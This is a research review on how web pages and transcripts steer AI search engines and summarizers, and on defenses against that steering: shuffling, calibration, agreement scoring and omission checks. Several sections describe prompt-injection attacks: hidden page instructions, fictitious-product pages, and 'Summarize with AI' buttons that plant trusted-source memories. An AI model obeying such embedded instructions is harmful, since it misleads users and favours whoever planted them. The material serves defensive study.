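A page about an invented subject has an advantage at all three stages. Almost no other page contains a phrase like "dual proof login shielding", so nearly any ranking method will place the page near the top once the engine has indexed it. The model then has no competing source to cite and probably learned nothing in training that would contradict the page. An author faces strong competition at every stage on a question such as which internet provider is best.

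The questions in the data-void study also made the page easier to find, because they always contained the invented term or claim, on the assumption that someone had already told the reader about it. A general question about login security would probably not have led to the page.

Researchers have good reason to use invented subjects, since it is hard to prove where an engine found a common claim. But the success rates in these tests are probably close to an upper limit for ordinary subjects. They apply best to an author who is the first to write about something. For example, a company that gives its new product an unusual name may be the main source on it for a while, whether or not its claims are accurate.

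### Comparing pages on established subjects

Most authors write about subjects that many other pages cover, and the evidence on such subjects is mainly observational. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about American home internet service every day for 90 days, and 55 questions about specialized business software over the same period. The answers contained 468,037 citations.

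The obvious analysis, checking whether cited pages have more FAQ sections or summary boxes than other pages, can be very misleading. Suppose a popular website gets 10 citations per page and an obscure one gets 2, whatever is on the page. Each has 100 pages, and 80 of the popular site's pages have an FAQ section, compared with 20 of the obscure site's. Pages with an FAQ section then average 8.4 citations and pages without one average 3.6, although the FAQ sections have no effect. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across combined groups disappears or reverses within each group.

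Kumar (2026) reports in *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* that household names appeared in 73% of relevant AI answers, mid-sized brands in 44% and small ones in 11%. Kumar's company, Ranqo, sells brand tracking, but a gap this large is plausible. In Chen and Koudas's data, FAQ sections appeared on 43% of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23% of those from the least-cited quarter.

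Chen and Koudas therefore compared each page only with other pages on the same website. The table shows how many more citations pages with each feature received in the home internet data.

| Feature | Across websites | Within the same website |
|---|---|---|
| FAQ section | +18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | +20.9% | +6.9% |
| Named author | +14.9% | −4.6% |
| Structured data for search engines | +7.5% | −5.3% |
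| Faster page (one standard deviation) | +11.7% | −1.1% |

All the differences across websites were statistically significant, but none within websites were, and the large benefits in the first column mostly disappear when pages are compared within a website. The features may still have some effect. A summary box could bring a small gain, and pages on one website often share a template, which leaves few differences to compare.

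Pages that matched the questions more closely did get more citations. Compared with others on the same website, a page had 14.1% more citations if its title was one standard deviation closer to the questions, and 15.5% more if its best-matching paragraph was. Relevance to the question also helped in Wan, Wallace and Klein's experiments.

Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, reached similar conclusions from about two million citations by four engines. Their firm, Discovered Labs, runs a platform that monitors AI citations, and the data came from 19 business-software companies. How well a page matched the questions was again the strongest page-level predictor of citations. Comparisons across websites are unreliable, as the results for page speed show. Faster pages had fewer citations in Moore and Dunne's data and more in Chen and Koudas's,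 but neither study found a clear effect within websites. Moore and Dunne overstate the case against FAQ sections in their abstract, where they describe the benefits as reversing or falling to zero. Their results still include a gain of about 5% on third-party pages.

### Retrieval and change over time

To find out why page features explained so little, Chen and Koudas sent their questions to ChatGPT's model again through an interface that shows its searches and the pages they return. For each question, the model ran about four searches, looked at 26 pages on average and cited three. All 22,315 addresses it cited came from its own searches. It cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those ranked between 11th and 20th.

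How often and how high a page came up in these searches explained 32% of the variation in citations between pages on the same website, while fourteen page features together explained 2.8%. This comparison overstates the importance of retrieval, because a model that cites only what it retrieves will cite frequently retrieved pages more, and a page's text helps determine whether a search returns it. The features also did not measure whether a page had the facts the question needed, so the 2.8% is weaker evidence against the value of good content than against the value of feature checklists.

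Position bias accounted for part of the advantage of a high rank. In a separate experiment, Chen and Koudas gave the models eight sources in eight different orders. GPT-5.4 nano, the small model they used for ChatGPT, cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. Gemini's small model showed no such preference. In Selvam and Ghosh's smaller swaps, position had no reliable effect on the full GPT-5.4.

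Ranking high in Google did not put a page high in ChatGPT's results. Ninety-seven percent of the pages that ChatGPT's searches returned were missing from Google's top 50 for the same searches. Puerto and colleagues found that moving a page to the front of the context window worked better than rewriting it, but ordinary search engine optimization may not be enough to get it there.

The results were also unstable. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on one day, the cited pages overlapped by only 15%. Averaging over many answers helps, but the averages also change over time. Within a two-week period, about two thirds of the variation in citations between pages on the same website was repeatable. For ChatGPT, periods two weeks apart shared 40% of this variation, and periods ten weeks apart shared only 14%.

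This is a problem for a publisher who rewrites a page in July and checks its citations in September, because any difference may come from changes to the engine rather than to the page. A fairer test would be to rewrite some pages, leave similar ones on the same website unchanged, and compare the two groups over the same weeks. Neither study did this, so their findings remain associations. Chen and Koudas also used small models through a programming interface, and the public apps may behave differently.

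### Earlier attacks on live systems

The first tests on live engines were more aggressive than ordinary content shaping. For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) created web pages for fictitious cameras and included text designed to bias the model's choice. When they asked Microsoft's Bing to recommend a camera, it recommended a fictitious one slightly more often than real ones from Nikon or Fujifilm. A similar attack made a language model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose one plugin over a comparable competitor.

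Unlike a page in a data void, the fictitious camera had to compete with well-known products, and it beat them. But the attack relied on instructions embedded in the page, so it is weak evidence of what an author can achieve with honest headings or a clear summary. Also in 2024, Pfrommer and colleagues published a related attack, which Chen and Koudas describe as using injected text to promote products in conversational search engines' rankings.

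The experiments with invented topics did not retest these attacks, because their pages contained no instructions to the model. Microsoft (2026) reports that it could no longer reproduce multiple manipulations of its Copilot assistant that others had reported. It does not say which ones, so it is unclear whether the camera attack still works. The 2024 results are best read as evidence about that year's engines.

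### Hidden instructions in pages and buttons

Hidden instructions can change a summary without changing what the reader sees on the page. *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (Verma and Yadav, 2025) tested this with 282 web pages, half of which contained an instruction in code that browsers do not display. Two open models summarized each page in a paragraph, and a person checked whether the summary had followed the instruction.

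Llama 4 Scout followed the hidden instructions on 41 of 140 pages (29%) and Gemma 9B on 22 (16%). In one case, the hidden text told the model to write like a pirate, and the summary of a customer review page began "Avast ye, matey!" A reader would notice that at once, but would not notice if the text had told the model to leave out the negative reviews.

These rates may not apply to live engines, because Verma and Yadav gave the models the full code of each page along with its visible text, and many systems remove most of the code first. They also report that clean and altered pages produced quite different summaries, but they did not measure how much summaries of the same clean page can differ, so the manual check is better evidence.

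Companies are already using another kind of hidden instruction. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, meant to influence an assistant's memory. Many of the links were behind buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

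All the companies were real businesses, including health and finance sites and a security vendor. Free tools make such buttons easy to add. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they worked, and notes that their effect varied between assistants and over time.

The summary the user asked for may be accurate. If the attack works, it affects later conversations, where the assistant may favor the company because it treats the planted memory as the user's own preference. Separating the user's instructions from web page text would not necessarily stop this, because the request arrives as if the user had written it. Users can still check where a button leads before clicking it, and look through their assistant's saved memories for entries they did not create.

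## Making the summarizer harder to steer

Hidden instructions work because a model may follow them when it was only supposed to summarize the text. Operators can reduce this risk and the effects of position, wording and unreliable sources, but each defense mainly addresses one of these problems.

| Defense | Lever it weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separating instructions from data | Commands hidden in a source | Special training of the model |
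| Shuffling sources and voting | Order of the sources | Several summaries instead of one |
| Attention calibration | Order, including order within a text | Access to the model's internals |
| Restating sources as plain claims | Wording and formatting | Loss of labels that carry meaning |
| Scoring sources by agreement | False or manipulative sources | Many model calls, and some correct sources |

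### Separating instructions from data

A language model receives its instructions and the source text as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where the source begins and ends, and train the model to follow only what the operator and user ask. If this worked perfectly, a line on a web page telling any AI to recommend a product would influence the summary no more than any other sentence on the page.

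Deleting everything that looks like a command is a cruder solution. If a manager's email asks the finance team to stop paying a supplier, that request is the main point, and a good summary has to report it.

Even perfect separation of instructions from the text being summarized would do little against content shaping. "The key takeaway is that legal needs two more weeks" contains no command, and a summarizer has to use statements like this to decide what matters. Separation would weaken a cue phrase only if the phrase works by resembling a command, as "remember this" might. Martinez makes a similar point about AI search, where helpful rewrites and hidden instructions both reach the engine through the text it reads. He would tell them apart by whether the text is truthful, preserves the original meaning, discloses what it is doing and contains no hidden instructions, but separation helps only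 with the last of these.

### Shuffling and voting

Suppose an AI search engine summarizes three web pages. A point has a 90% chance of inclusion if its page comes first, 40% if it comes second and 60% if it comes third. If the engine shuffles the pages before each summary, every author has the same chance:

(0.9 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 3 ≈ 0.63

A publisher then gains nothing from ranking first among the three. But each summary still favors whichever page happened to come first, so an individual reader is no better off. Voting can help the reader. The engine could write three summaries, rotating the pages so that each occupies every position once, and keep only the points that appear in at least two. If the runs are independent, a point from any of the pages has a 21.6% chance of appearing in all three summaries and a 49.2% chance of appearing in exactly two, so its chance of being kept is about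 71%.

When there are few sources, rotating their order is safer than shuffling them randomly. If you shuffle three pages three times, the same page comes first every time in one case out of nine.

Chhikara, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *LaMSUM*, used shuffling and voting to summarize reports of harassment from a citizen reporting platform. They had between 545 and 867 posts for each of five cities, and each summary consisted of 50 posts copied from the collection. Their method has four steps:

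1. Divide the posts into chunks of 100.
2. Put each chunk in three random orders, and have a model select 50 posts from each version.
3. Treat the three selections as ballots and choose 50 winners.
4. Pool the winners from all the chunks and repeat until only 50 posts remain.

The models sometimes changed the wording of posts they were supposed to copy, so a program matched each selected post to the closest original.

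The researchers tried three voting rules. Plurality voting takes the posts with the most votes. Under the Borda count, the model ranks all the posts, and each post gets one point for every post ranked below it. Under proportional approval voting, a ballot's first winning post counts as 1, its second as 1/2, its third as 1/3 and so on. Suppose three ballots choose posts A and B, two choose C and D, and there is room for two posts. Plurality voting picks A and B. Proportional approval voting scores that pair at 3 × (1 + 1/2) = 4.5 and A and C at 3 + 2 = 5, so it ranks the mixed pair higher.

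Shuffling and voting increased the word overlap between summaries and experts' selections for all four models tested. Proportional approval voting did best. The Borda count did worse than expected, partly because models sometimes returned the posts in their original order or in reverse.

These results show that the summaries improved, but not necessarily that they became harder to steer. Combining three selections can improve a summary even if position has no effect. The researchers could have checked this by also combining three selections from the same order, with the temperature high enough to make them differ. Proportional approval voting may also preserve some position effects. In the example above, C beats B with fewer votes, and C might have received its two votes because some orders happened to put it early.

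The procedure also leaves some advantages of position. With only three shuffles, one post in eight lands in the first half of its chunk every time. A final chunk of 50 posts or fewer also goes to the next round without any selection. In the city with 625 posts, the last 25 would skip selection in the first two rounds if the program kept the pooled posts in order. Shuffling the whole collection before each round would solve this with almost no extra computation. Most of the added computation comes from repeating the selection, which would take 36 model calls for that city instead of 12.

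Shuffling doesn't address the influence of a post's content or length. In almost every city, the selected posts had more words than those chosen by other methods. That may be appropriate, since the experts preferred detailed posts, but it means an author could still gain by writing more.

### Why shuffling works between documents only

The order of separate posts in a collection should not affect their summary. Ma cites a 2024 study by Olabisi and Agrawal in which summaries of tweets sorted by dialect could favor whichever group's tweets came first. Shuffling the tweets would remove that advantage without making any single tweet harder to understand.

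Shuffling a meeting transcript can change its meaning. If the team agrees on a May launch at 10:05 and changes it to June at 10:40, a shuffled transcript could make May look like the final decision. A phrase such as "that plan" could also end up before the plan it refers to. Chhikara and colleagues likewise distinguish standalone posts from the chapters of a book. For connected posts, they suggest grouping the original post with its comments.

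A notetaker could similarly shuffle whole agenda items while keeping the order within each one, but whoever spoke first on an item would keep any advantage from doing so. Shuffling web pages has the same limitation, because a key sentence at the top of a page stays there wherever the page is placed.

Votes are also harder to count for abstractive summaries than for copied posts, because three summaries may express the same point in three ways. Wan and colleagues had a model combine summaries written from differently ordered input, and the result was less faithful than an ordinary summary. A program could instead split the summaries into claims and count how many summaries contain each claim, which would avoid another round of free rewriting.

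### Correcting position bias inside the model

Attention calibration leaves the text in its original order and changes how the model weights it. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, assumed that the attention a document receives is roughly the sum of its relevance and a bonus for its position. To estimate the bonus, they put a meaningless dummy document in the same position and subtracted the attention it received:

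calibrated attention = attention to the document − attention to the dummy in the same place

Suppose the first document receives 0.08 and a dummy in the same position receives 0.07, while the tenth document receives 0.05 and a dummy in that position receives 0.01. The first document appears more relevant before calibration, but subtracting the dummy scores puts the tenth ahead, 0.04 to 0.01.

The researchers tested this on questions with 20 documents, placing the only one that contained the answer in the middle. In Vicuna 7B, an older open model, that document was among the three with the most attention for 20.5% of questions, barely above the 15% expected by chance. Calibration raised this to 68.3%, which suggests that position bias had hidden a signal of relevance in the model's attention. Using calibrated attention to generate answers raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

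Calibration could in principle be used on a meeting transcript because it does not reorder anything. But it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model through an API usually lacks. It also would not remove the effect of capital letters. If capitals attract extra attention and the dummy contains no capitals, that extra attention remains after the subtraction and counts as relevance.

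Later results are mixed. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that an automated research system designed and ran. The system tested a related method that moves the documents receiving the most attention to the end, where some models use them best. On one model from the Llama 2 family, accuracy was 47.2% after one sort, 55.8% after one sort with a position correction and 70.7% after five ordinary sorts. On another model, the correction changed nothing. The system tuned the correction on the same questions used to test it, so even the partial success may be overstated.

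In *Towards Order Fairness*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared other remedies on Llama 3.2 3B. They gave the model each question with its documents in eight random orders. Consistency is the share of the eight answers that matched the most common one, averaged across questions. This table shows results for SearchQA, a set of questions with web search results.

| Method | Accuracy | Consistency |
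|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.7% | 81.2% |
| Telling the model to ignore order | 58.4% | 81.1% |
| Changing attention and position information (PINE) | 52.2% | 75.3% |
| Adjusting position-related internal values (SPHS) | 47.8% | 67.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shuffled copies | 56.3% | 86.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on shuffled copies | 62.5% | 84.7% |

Telling the model to ignore order had almost no effect, so operators cannot rely on a prompt instruction. The two internal corrections reduced both consistency and accuracy. Fine-tuning on shuffled copies improved consistency but lowered accuracy, because the model gave the same wrong answer more often.

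The reinforcement learning method did best overall. Chu and colleagues describe its reward as a balance between accuracy and stability. But they gave the two parts equal weight, and the stability part then cancels out:

½ (average for the question − average for the batch) + ½ (this answer − average for the question) = ½ (this answer − average for the batch)

Each answer scored 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, so training rewarded right answers regardless of the order of the sources. This makes sense for questions with known answers, but a summary has no single right answer. Developers would need to score something else, such as whether the summary includes the same claims when the sources are reordered.

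Letting a model reason before it answers requires no access to its internals. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. Without reasoning, the model failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 of them and did not cite the most relevant document in 18. Reasoning seems to help the model compare its sources, which should help with summaries too, but it takes more computation and time. Since the best current models show only small position effects when answering questions, an operator should measure the effect on its own summaries before adopting any of these remedies.

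None of these methods corrects bias in retrieval. Search engines that compare the meanings of texts can have their own position bias. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes a benchmark in which this bias was widespread among ten models used for such searches and grew with document length. A publisher could therefore benefit from putting the main point at the top even if the summarizer shuffled every page it received. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) adapts calibration to retrieval. Its method divides a page into equal stretches and gives each the same total attention, which takes only two passes through the model.

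### Restating sources as plain claims

To reduce the influence of wording and emphasis, a system could normalize its sources before choosing what to include. This is a proposal, and it would work in three steps:

1. A program removes bold type, decorative capitals and other formatting.
2. A model restates each source separately as a complete list of short claims in a uniform style.
3. Another model call selects from the combined claims without seeing the original texts.

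Evron and Schneier's sentence about "the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun" would become three claims: the project has produced efficiency gains, it is over budget, and the speaker expects the overrun to be temporary. The overrun would then be considered for the summary on the same terms as the gains. Dillitzer and colleagues suggested that reasoning models do something similar when they restate a problem in their own words, which might explain why they seem unaffected by capital letters.

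The second step should ask for every claim, because if the model has to leave some out, cue phrases could influence which ones it omits. The list would need to include who made each claim and how certain they were. The system should also merge duplicates, or an author who made the same point five times would have five entries.

The difficulty is that some labels carry information that a summary needs.

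| In the source | After removing the label | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| The key takeaway is that legal needs two more weeks. | Legal needs two more weeks. | The speaker's view of its importance |
| The decision is to launch in June. | Launch in June. | The fact that the team has decided |
| Action item: legal reviews the contract by Friday. | Legal reviews the contract by Friday. | The fact that this is an assigned task |
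| A list under the heading "Options we rejected" | A list of options | The fact that the team rejected them |

The first loss is usually acceptable, but the other three could make the summary wrong. The system could record whether each claim is a fact, an opinion, a proposal, a decision or a task, instead of deleting every label. It could then ignore claims of importance but still report decisions. A speaker could still announce a decision that nobody had made, so the model should check the replies for agreement or objections before recording a decision.

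Capitals need similar care. They can show which word a speaker contrasted with another, as in Pasternak's example sentences, and they distinguish "US" from "us". Converting everything to lower case would remove this information.

Normalization could also make it possible to shuffle claims from a single meeting. Once "launch in May" has a note saying that the team later changed the date to June, the claims no longer depend on their order. But this works only if the model detects the change, and a missed correction would be hard to spot afterwards.

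Normalizing sources into plain claims would not stop an author from choosing convenient facts or inventing them. A false statistic might even look more credible as a plain claim than in a promotional paragraph. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models dropped caveats when summarizing research, and normalization could remove them too. It would also require at least one more model call per source, plus the work of reading a long list of claims.

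A good test would reuse pairs of transcripts that differ only in a cue phrase and measure the inclusion effect with and without normalization. The experimenter would also count how many real decisions the summaries still reported as decisions, because normalization would not be worth using if it made cue phrases useless by losing half the decisions.

### Scoring sources by agreement

The defenses so far treat all sources as equally trustworthy. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, designed a method that tries to remove unreliable sources and give authors a reason to be accurate. They call it Truthful Text Summarization. It works as follows:

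1. Divide the sources at random into two groups.
2. Summarize each group separately and split each summary into single claims.
3. Have a model record whether each source supports, contradicts or does not address the claims from the other group.
4. Score each source by its agreement with the others.
5. Remove the sources that score below a threshold, and write the final summary from the rest.

Using claims from the other group prevents authors from choosing the claims on which the system judges them. For source i, another source j and claim k, the score is

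agreement of i and j on claim k − agreement between i on claim l and j on claim m

where l and m are two other claims picked at random. Agreement is 1 if both sources support or both contradict, and 0 otherwise. The system averages this over all the claims and other sources.

The subtraction removes credit for agreement that doesn't depend on the particular claim. Suppose source j supports two of four claims and contradicts the other two. A source with the same opinions agrees with j on all four. When one source's position on a claim is compared with the other's position on a different claim, they match a third of the time, so the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A source that supports everything agrees with j half the time in both comparisons, so it scores zero.

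The expected score depends on how informative a source is, which is the chance that it supports a true claim minus the chance that it supports a false one. A source that supports 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones has an informativeness of 0.7. If it deliberately reverses a quarter of its positions, this falls to 0.35. For a set of claims of which a share π is true, the expected score is

2π(1 − π) × the source's coverage × its informativeness × the average of coverage × informativeness among the others

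Jiang and colleagues prove that, as the number of claims grows, no strategy gives a source a better payoff than checking the facts and reporting them honestly. Any strategy that ignores the facts does strictly worse.

The proof assumes that the claims are independent, that sources make independent errors, and that the other sources are informative on average. It also assumes that the model identifies each source's position correctly and that appearing in the summary is worth more to an author than the effort of checking facts.

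The guarantee for a limited number of claims is much weaker than it sounds. The number required is at least

(9 / 2g²) × ln(2v / ε)

where v is the value of being included, ε is the largest gain from lying that the operator will tolerate, and g is a safety margin. Honest sources scored about 0.107 on one benchmark, which puts g at no more than about 0.054. Keeping the possible gain below a tenth of v would then take more than 4,500 claims, even if the operator worried only about sources that misreport half of them. The formula is conservative, but no ordinary search answer contains nearly that many claims, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

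The main experiments used seven sources for each question: four accurate paraphrases of a reference text, one short, correct answer, one deceptive page and one page with embedded instructions. The table shows how often the summary gave the right answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Prompt asking for majority claims only | 27.5% | 30.2% |
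| Summary limited to claims with majority support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These gains are large, but the ordinary summaries were surprisingly poor given that five of the seven sources were correct. The summarizer was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, and much of the improvement may come from removing the page with embedded instructions. A model that separated instructions from data might achieve part of that improvement with less work.

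A smaller test used 43 questions with real web pages, but the researchers added instructions to one page for each question. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%, a difference of about eight questions. The method separated the pages with instructions from accurate pages much more clearly than it separated deceptive ones. Pages with instructions scored 0.021, while deceptive pages averaged 0.047, almost the same as the lowest-scoring group of accurate pages at 0.049.

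The threshold is another weakness. If every source is right and supports every claim, they also agree on all the mismatched claims, so they all score zero. The threshold of 0.06 used in the main experiments would then exclude every source. Jiang and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold to the type of question, but an engine would also need to skip the filter when nothing is in dispute.

The short, correct source averaged 0.039 on Natural Questions and 0.053 on ClashEval, so it usually fell below the threshold too. A source scores lower if it does not address the claims other sources discuss, but it loses no points for including a unique claim. Authors could respond by covering whatever competing pages cover, whether or not their readers need it.

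The method also does little to stop accurate sources from steering the summary, because the final version is based on their original text, including its headings, cue phrases and choice of emphasis. Running the method on seven sources costs about $0.07 per question. The researchers suggest running it on a sample of searches and using the results to build reputations for sources.

### Reranking by similarity

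Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, offer a much cheaper filter that never asks a model to judge claims. It retrieves ten documents instead of five, compares their text and keeps the five with the strongest connections to the rest. The idea is that a page written to attract a particular question will resemble the question more than it resembles honest pages on the subject. The connection between two documents is

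similarity to each other − 0.4 × (first document's similarity to the question + second document's similarity to the question)

or zero if the result is negative. Each document then repeatedly passes its score to the documents it is connected to, in proportion to the strength of each connection. Google's PageRank uses the same principle, with links between web pages in place of similarities.

In the main attack, a planted page began with the user's question and continued with text supporting a false answer. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 Turbo with one planted page per question. The last two columns show accuracy without an attack.

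| Dataset | Attack succeeds, no defense | Attack succeeds, GRADA | Accuracy, no defense | Accuracy, GRADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% | 3.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% | 8.5% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| HotpotQA | 59.0% | 10.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% |

The filter took about 0.05 seconds per question and reduced accuracy only slightly on the first two datasets. HotpotQA is different because its questions require facts from several documents. An article about a film and one about its director's birthplace may share few words, so the filter can discard one needed to answer the question.

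The penalty for resembling the question should reduce the advantage that Wan, Wallace and Klein found for pages that begin with the question, but it would also penalize an honest help page that repeats a customer's question before answering it. A false page that copied an accurate article and changed one number would probably pass, because its text would closely resemble the other sources.

### When unreliable sources agree

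Both filters use other sources to detect a bad one, so coordinated sources are the obvious threat. Jiang and colleagues tested a simple version of this attack with four sources that contradicted every claim. A scoring rule based on majority opinion gave these four the highest scores. Truthful Text Summarization gave them almost zero, because the four agreed with each other as much on mismatched claims as on matched ones. Its summaries were right 74.2% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the majority rule.

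However, the four sources also lowered the honest sources' scores to about 0.03. The researchers used a threshold of 0.01 in this test. The usual threshold of 0.06 would have excluded most of the honest sources as well, and an operator would not know in advance which threshold to use.

A more careful group of sources would support the true claims and all add the same false claim. They would appear informative, but their errors would no longer be independent, so the guarantee would not apply. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that if ten sources support one claim and one source supports another, agreement alone gives no reason to believe the single source.

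Zheng and colleagues also assume that planted pages are a minority. When all five retrieved documents were planted and no defense was used, the attack always succeeded. They therefore tested one planted page per question, reasoning that a system could first merge near-identical pages. Merging would stop simple copies, but it might not stop articles that give different details and reach the same false conclusion.

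Creating such a group is cheap, as Liu and colleagues showed with a $14 order from a vendor. If the subject is invented, a vendor's posts might be the only relevant sources an engine could find, and each would confirm the others.

Jiang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to agreement with reputable sources, so that one official page could outweigh several unknown ones. This would make it harder for new publishers to correct an established source, even when they are right. The weights would also have to account for who wrote a page, because Liu and colleagues posted their invented claims on sites that AI search engines already cited often.

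## Checking finished summaries and setting rules for authors

A summary can be faithful in every sentence and still mislead, because steering favors one point over others. "The project is making the team more efficient" would pass a check for unsupported claims, even though it leaves out the cost overrun.

Operators often have a second language model, called a judge, compare a summary with its source. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice omissions in clinical notes, which AI scribes draft from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct version and a version containing one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. A judge succeeded if it scored the flawed note below the correct one, so guessing would give 0.5. Eight judge designs achieved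 between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

The researchers think this is because a false statement gives a model something to look up, while the question "is anything missing?" does not. Rewording the prompt or polling several judges did not solve the problem. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, limits this conclusion to the amount of reasoning judges normally use, so longer reasoning might help. People may not share the weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

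### Checking a list of facts

Detection improved when a model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this method.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Correct notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate check for each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt for the whole procedure | 36.9% | 6.2% |

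The separate checks show which fact is missing and how serious the loss is, but the single prompt costs about a tenth as much per note. Both miss most omissions. If 200 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the single prompt would flag about 74 of them and miss the other 126. It would also flag 50 of the 800 complete notes, so about 40% of its warnings would be false alarms.

The list comes from the same source as the summary, so an author's wording could influence it too. The researchers' extraction method recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations, so missing facts may not be the main risk. Judging which facts matter is harder. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details, they agreed barely more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18). Agreement rose to 0.66 with a written rubric, although the pair of models and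 the set of facts also changed.

An organization could write its own rubric before any meeting, for example one that requires the summary to include every decision, objection, cost and deadline. A speaker could not then exempt a cost overrun from the rubric by calling it "temporary".

### Changing a fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source, leaves the summary as it is, and measures whether a language model then gives the summary a lower probability. In one example, the source describes nearly three quarters of primary schools as doing well, and the researchers change this to two thirds. A summary that mentions three quarters now contradicts the source, so its probability should fall. A summary that mentions only "a large share" of schools should be less affected.

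The method works because a model can calculate a probability for each token of a text it did not write. The researchers average the logarithms of these probabilities over the summary's T tokens:

ℓ(summary | source) = (1/T) × sum of log p(token | source and earlier summary tokens)

The effect of the change is

Δ = ℓ(summary | original source) − ℓ(summary | changed source)

A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact. As an invented example, if the average log-probability per token of a 30-token summary falls from −1.20 to −1.28, Δ is 0.08, and the whole summary becomes about 11 times less likely (e^(30 × 0.08)). Because one replacement may be a poor choice, the researchers also average Δ over up to three replacements, such as "two thirds", "one half" and "one third".

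They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair included the chosen fact, and the other omitted it or made it vague. The table shows the AUROC, which is the chance that the method rates a random summary with an omission as more suspicious than a random complete one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

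| Change to the source | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One replacement | 0.71–0.78 |
| Average of up to three replacements | 0.76–0.83 |
| Fact deleted | 0.73–0.79 |
| Replacement taken from a different example | 0.53–0.55 |
| Unrelated passage deleted | 0.49–0.53 |
| One replacement, after subtracting the effect of a paraphrase | 0.59–0.62 |

The fourth and fifth rows show that the method responds to the chosen fact and not to just any edit. The best comparison method, which only checked whether the summary's text implied the fact, scored 0.64. However, the researchers had themselves adapted several comparison methods from published ones.

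Averaging over replacements helps less than it appears to, because the researchers' standard single replacement was a weak one. With the model Falcon-7B, averaging raised the score from 0.779 to 0.825. When the researchers instead picked a single replacement at random 20 times, the score averaged 0.809 and was never below 0.794.

The last row shows the main weakness, which Karkehabadi and colleagues acknowledge. If a summary copies words from its source, paraphrasing the source also makes the summary less likely, even though the facts are the same. Subtracting this effect removes most of the method's advantage over guessing. The method therefore partly measures copying, and a fact that the summary rewords might look omitted. Some of the drop may be noise, since subtracting one imprecise measurement from another makes the result less precise.

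The researchers also report construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, although excluding them hardly changed the scores. The method needs token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. It is also far from ready for a whole meeting, since the researchers limited each source to 3,500 characters, or roughly 600 words. With one replacement, Falcon-7B did best on quantities (0.89) and worst on the reasons for decisions (0.72), though these groups had only 20 and 24 pairs.

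Someone also has to choose which fact to test with COVERAGE-TRACE. A checklist can find candidates by itself, and its result is easier to explain to a reader than a change in log probability. COVERAGE-TRACE could then provide a second check on facts that the checklist marks as missing.

### Removing the suspected cue

Neither method explains why a fact is missing. The summarizer may have dropped the cost overrun because a speaker played it down, or because the summary was too short. A paired audit can distinguish these causes by applying the with-and-without comparison to a single transcript. The auditor replaces the speaker's contrast with a neutral sentence of the same length, such as "So far we have efficiency gains and also a temporary cost overrun", and summarizes both versions several times. The auditor then counts how often each version's summaries include the promoted point and the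 points it may have displaced.

For tests on web pages, Martinez recommends a placebo edit of similar length and suggests seven or eight repetitions as a starting point. That number comes from a small study of Swiss search queries, so an auditor should be ready to run more.

Suppose the overrun appears in one of eight summaries of the original transcript and in six of eight summaries of the neutral version. If the wording had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. A split of three and six could easily occur by chance (p ≈ 0.31). The auditor can treat the runs as separate results because the question concerns only this transcript. The same runs would not be good evidence about contrasts in general.

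An audit like this needs the notetaker's own model and settings, which the vendor has but people in the meeting may not. It also takes 16 summaries to test one sentence, so it suits disputes better than routine checks. A positive result shows that the wording changed the summary, but not that the speaker intended it to.

### Reviewing the record of a meeting

There is little evidence on how often notetakers miss decisions. *OSynth*, built by researchers at the notetaker company Otter.ai, gives no figure for missed decisions, even though its synthetic meetings come with an exact record of what the participants decided. Its judge scored how many important facts each summary covered, but the published tables contain only the scores for faithfulness and coherence.

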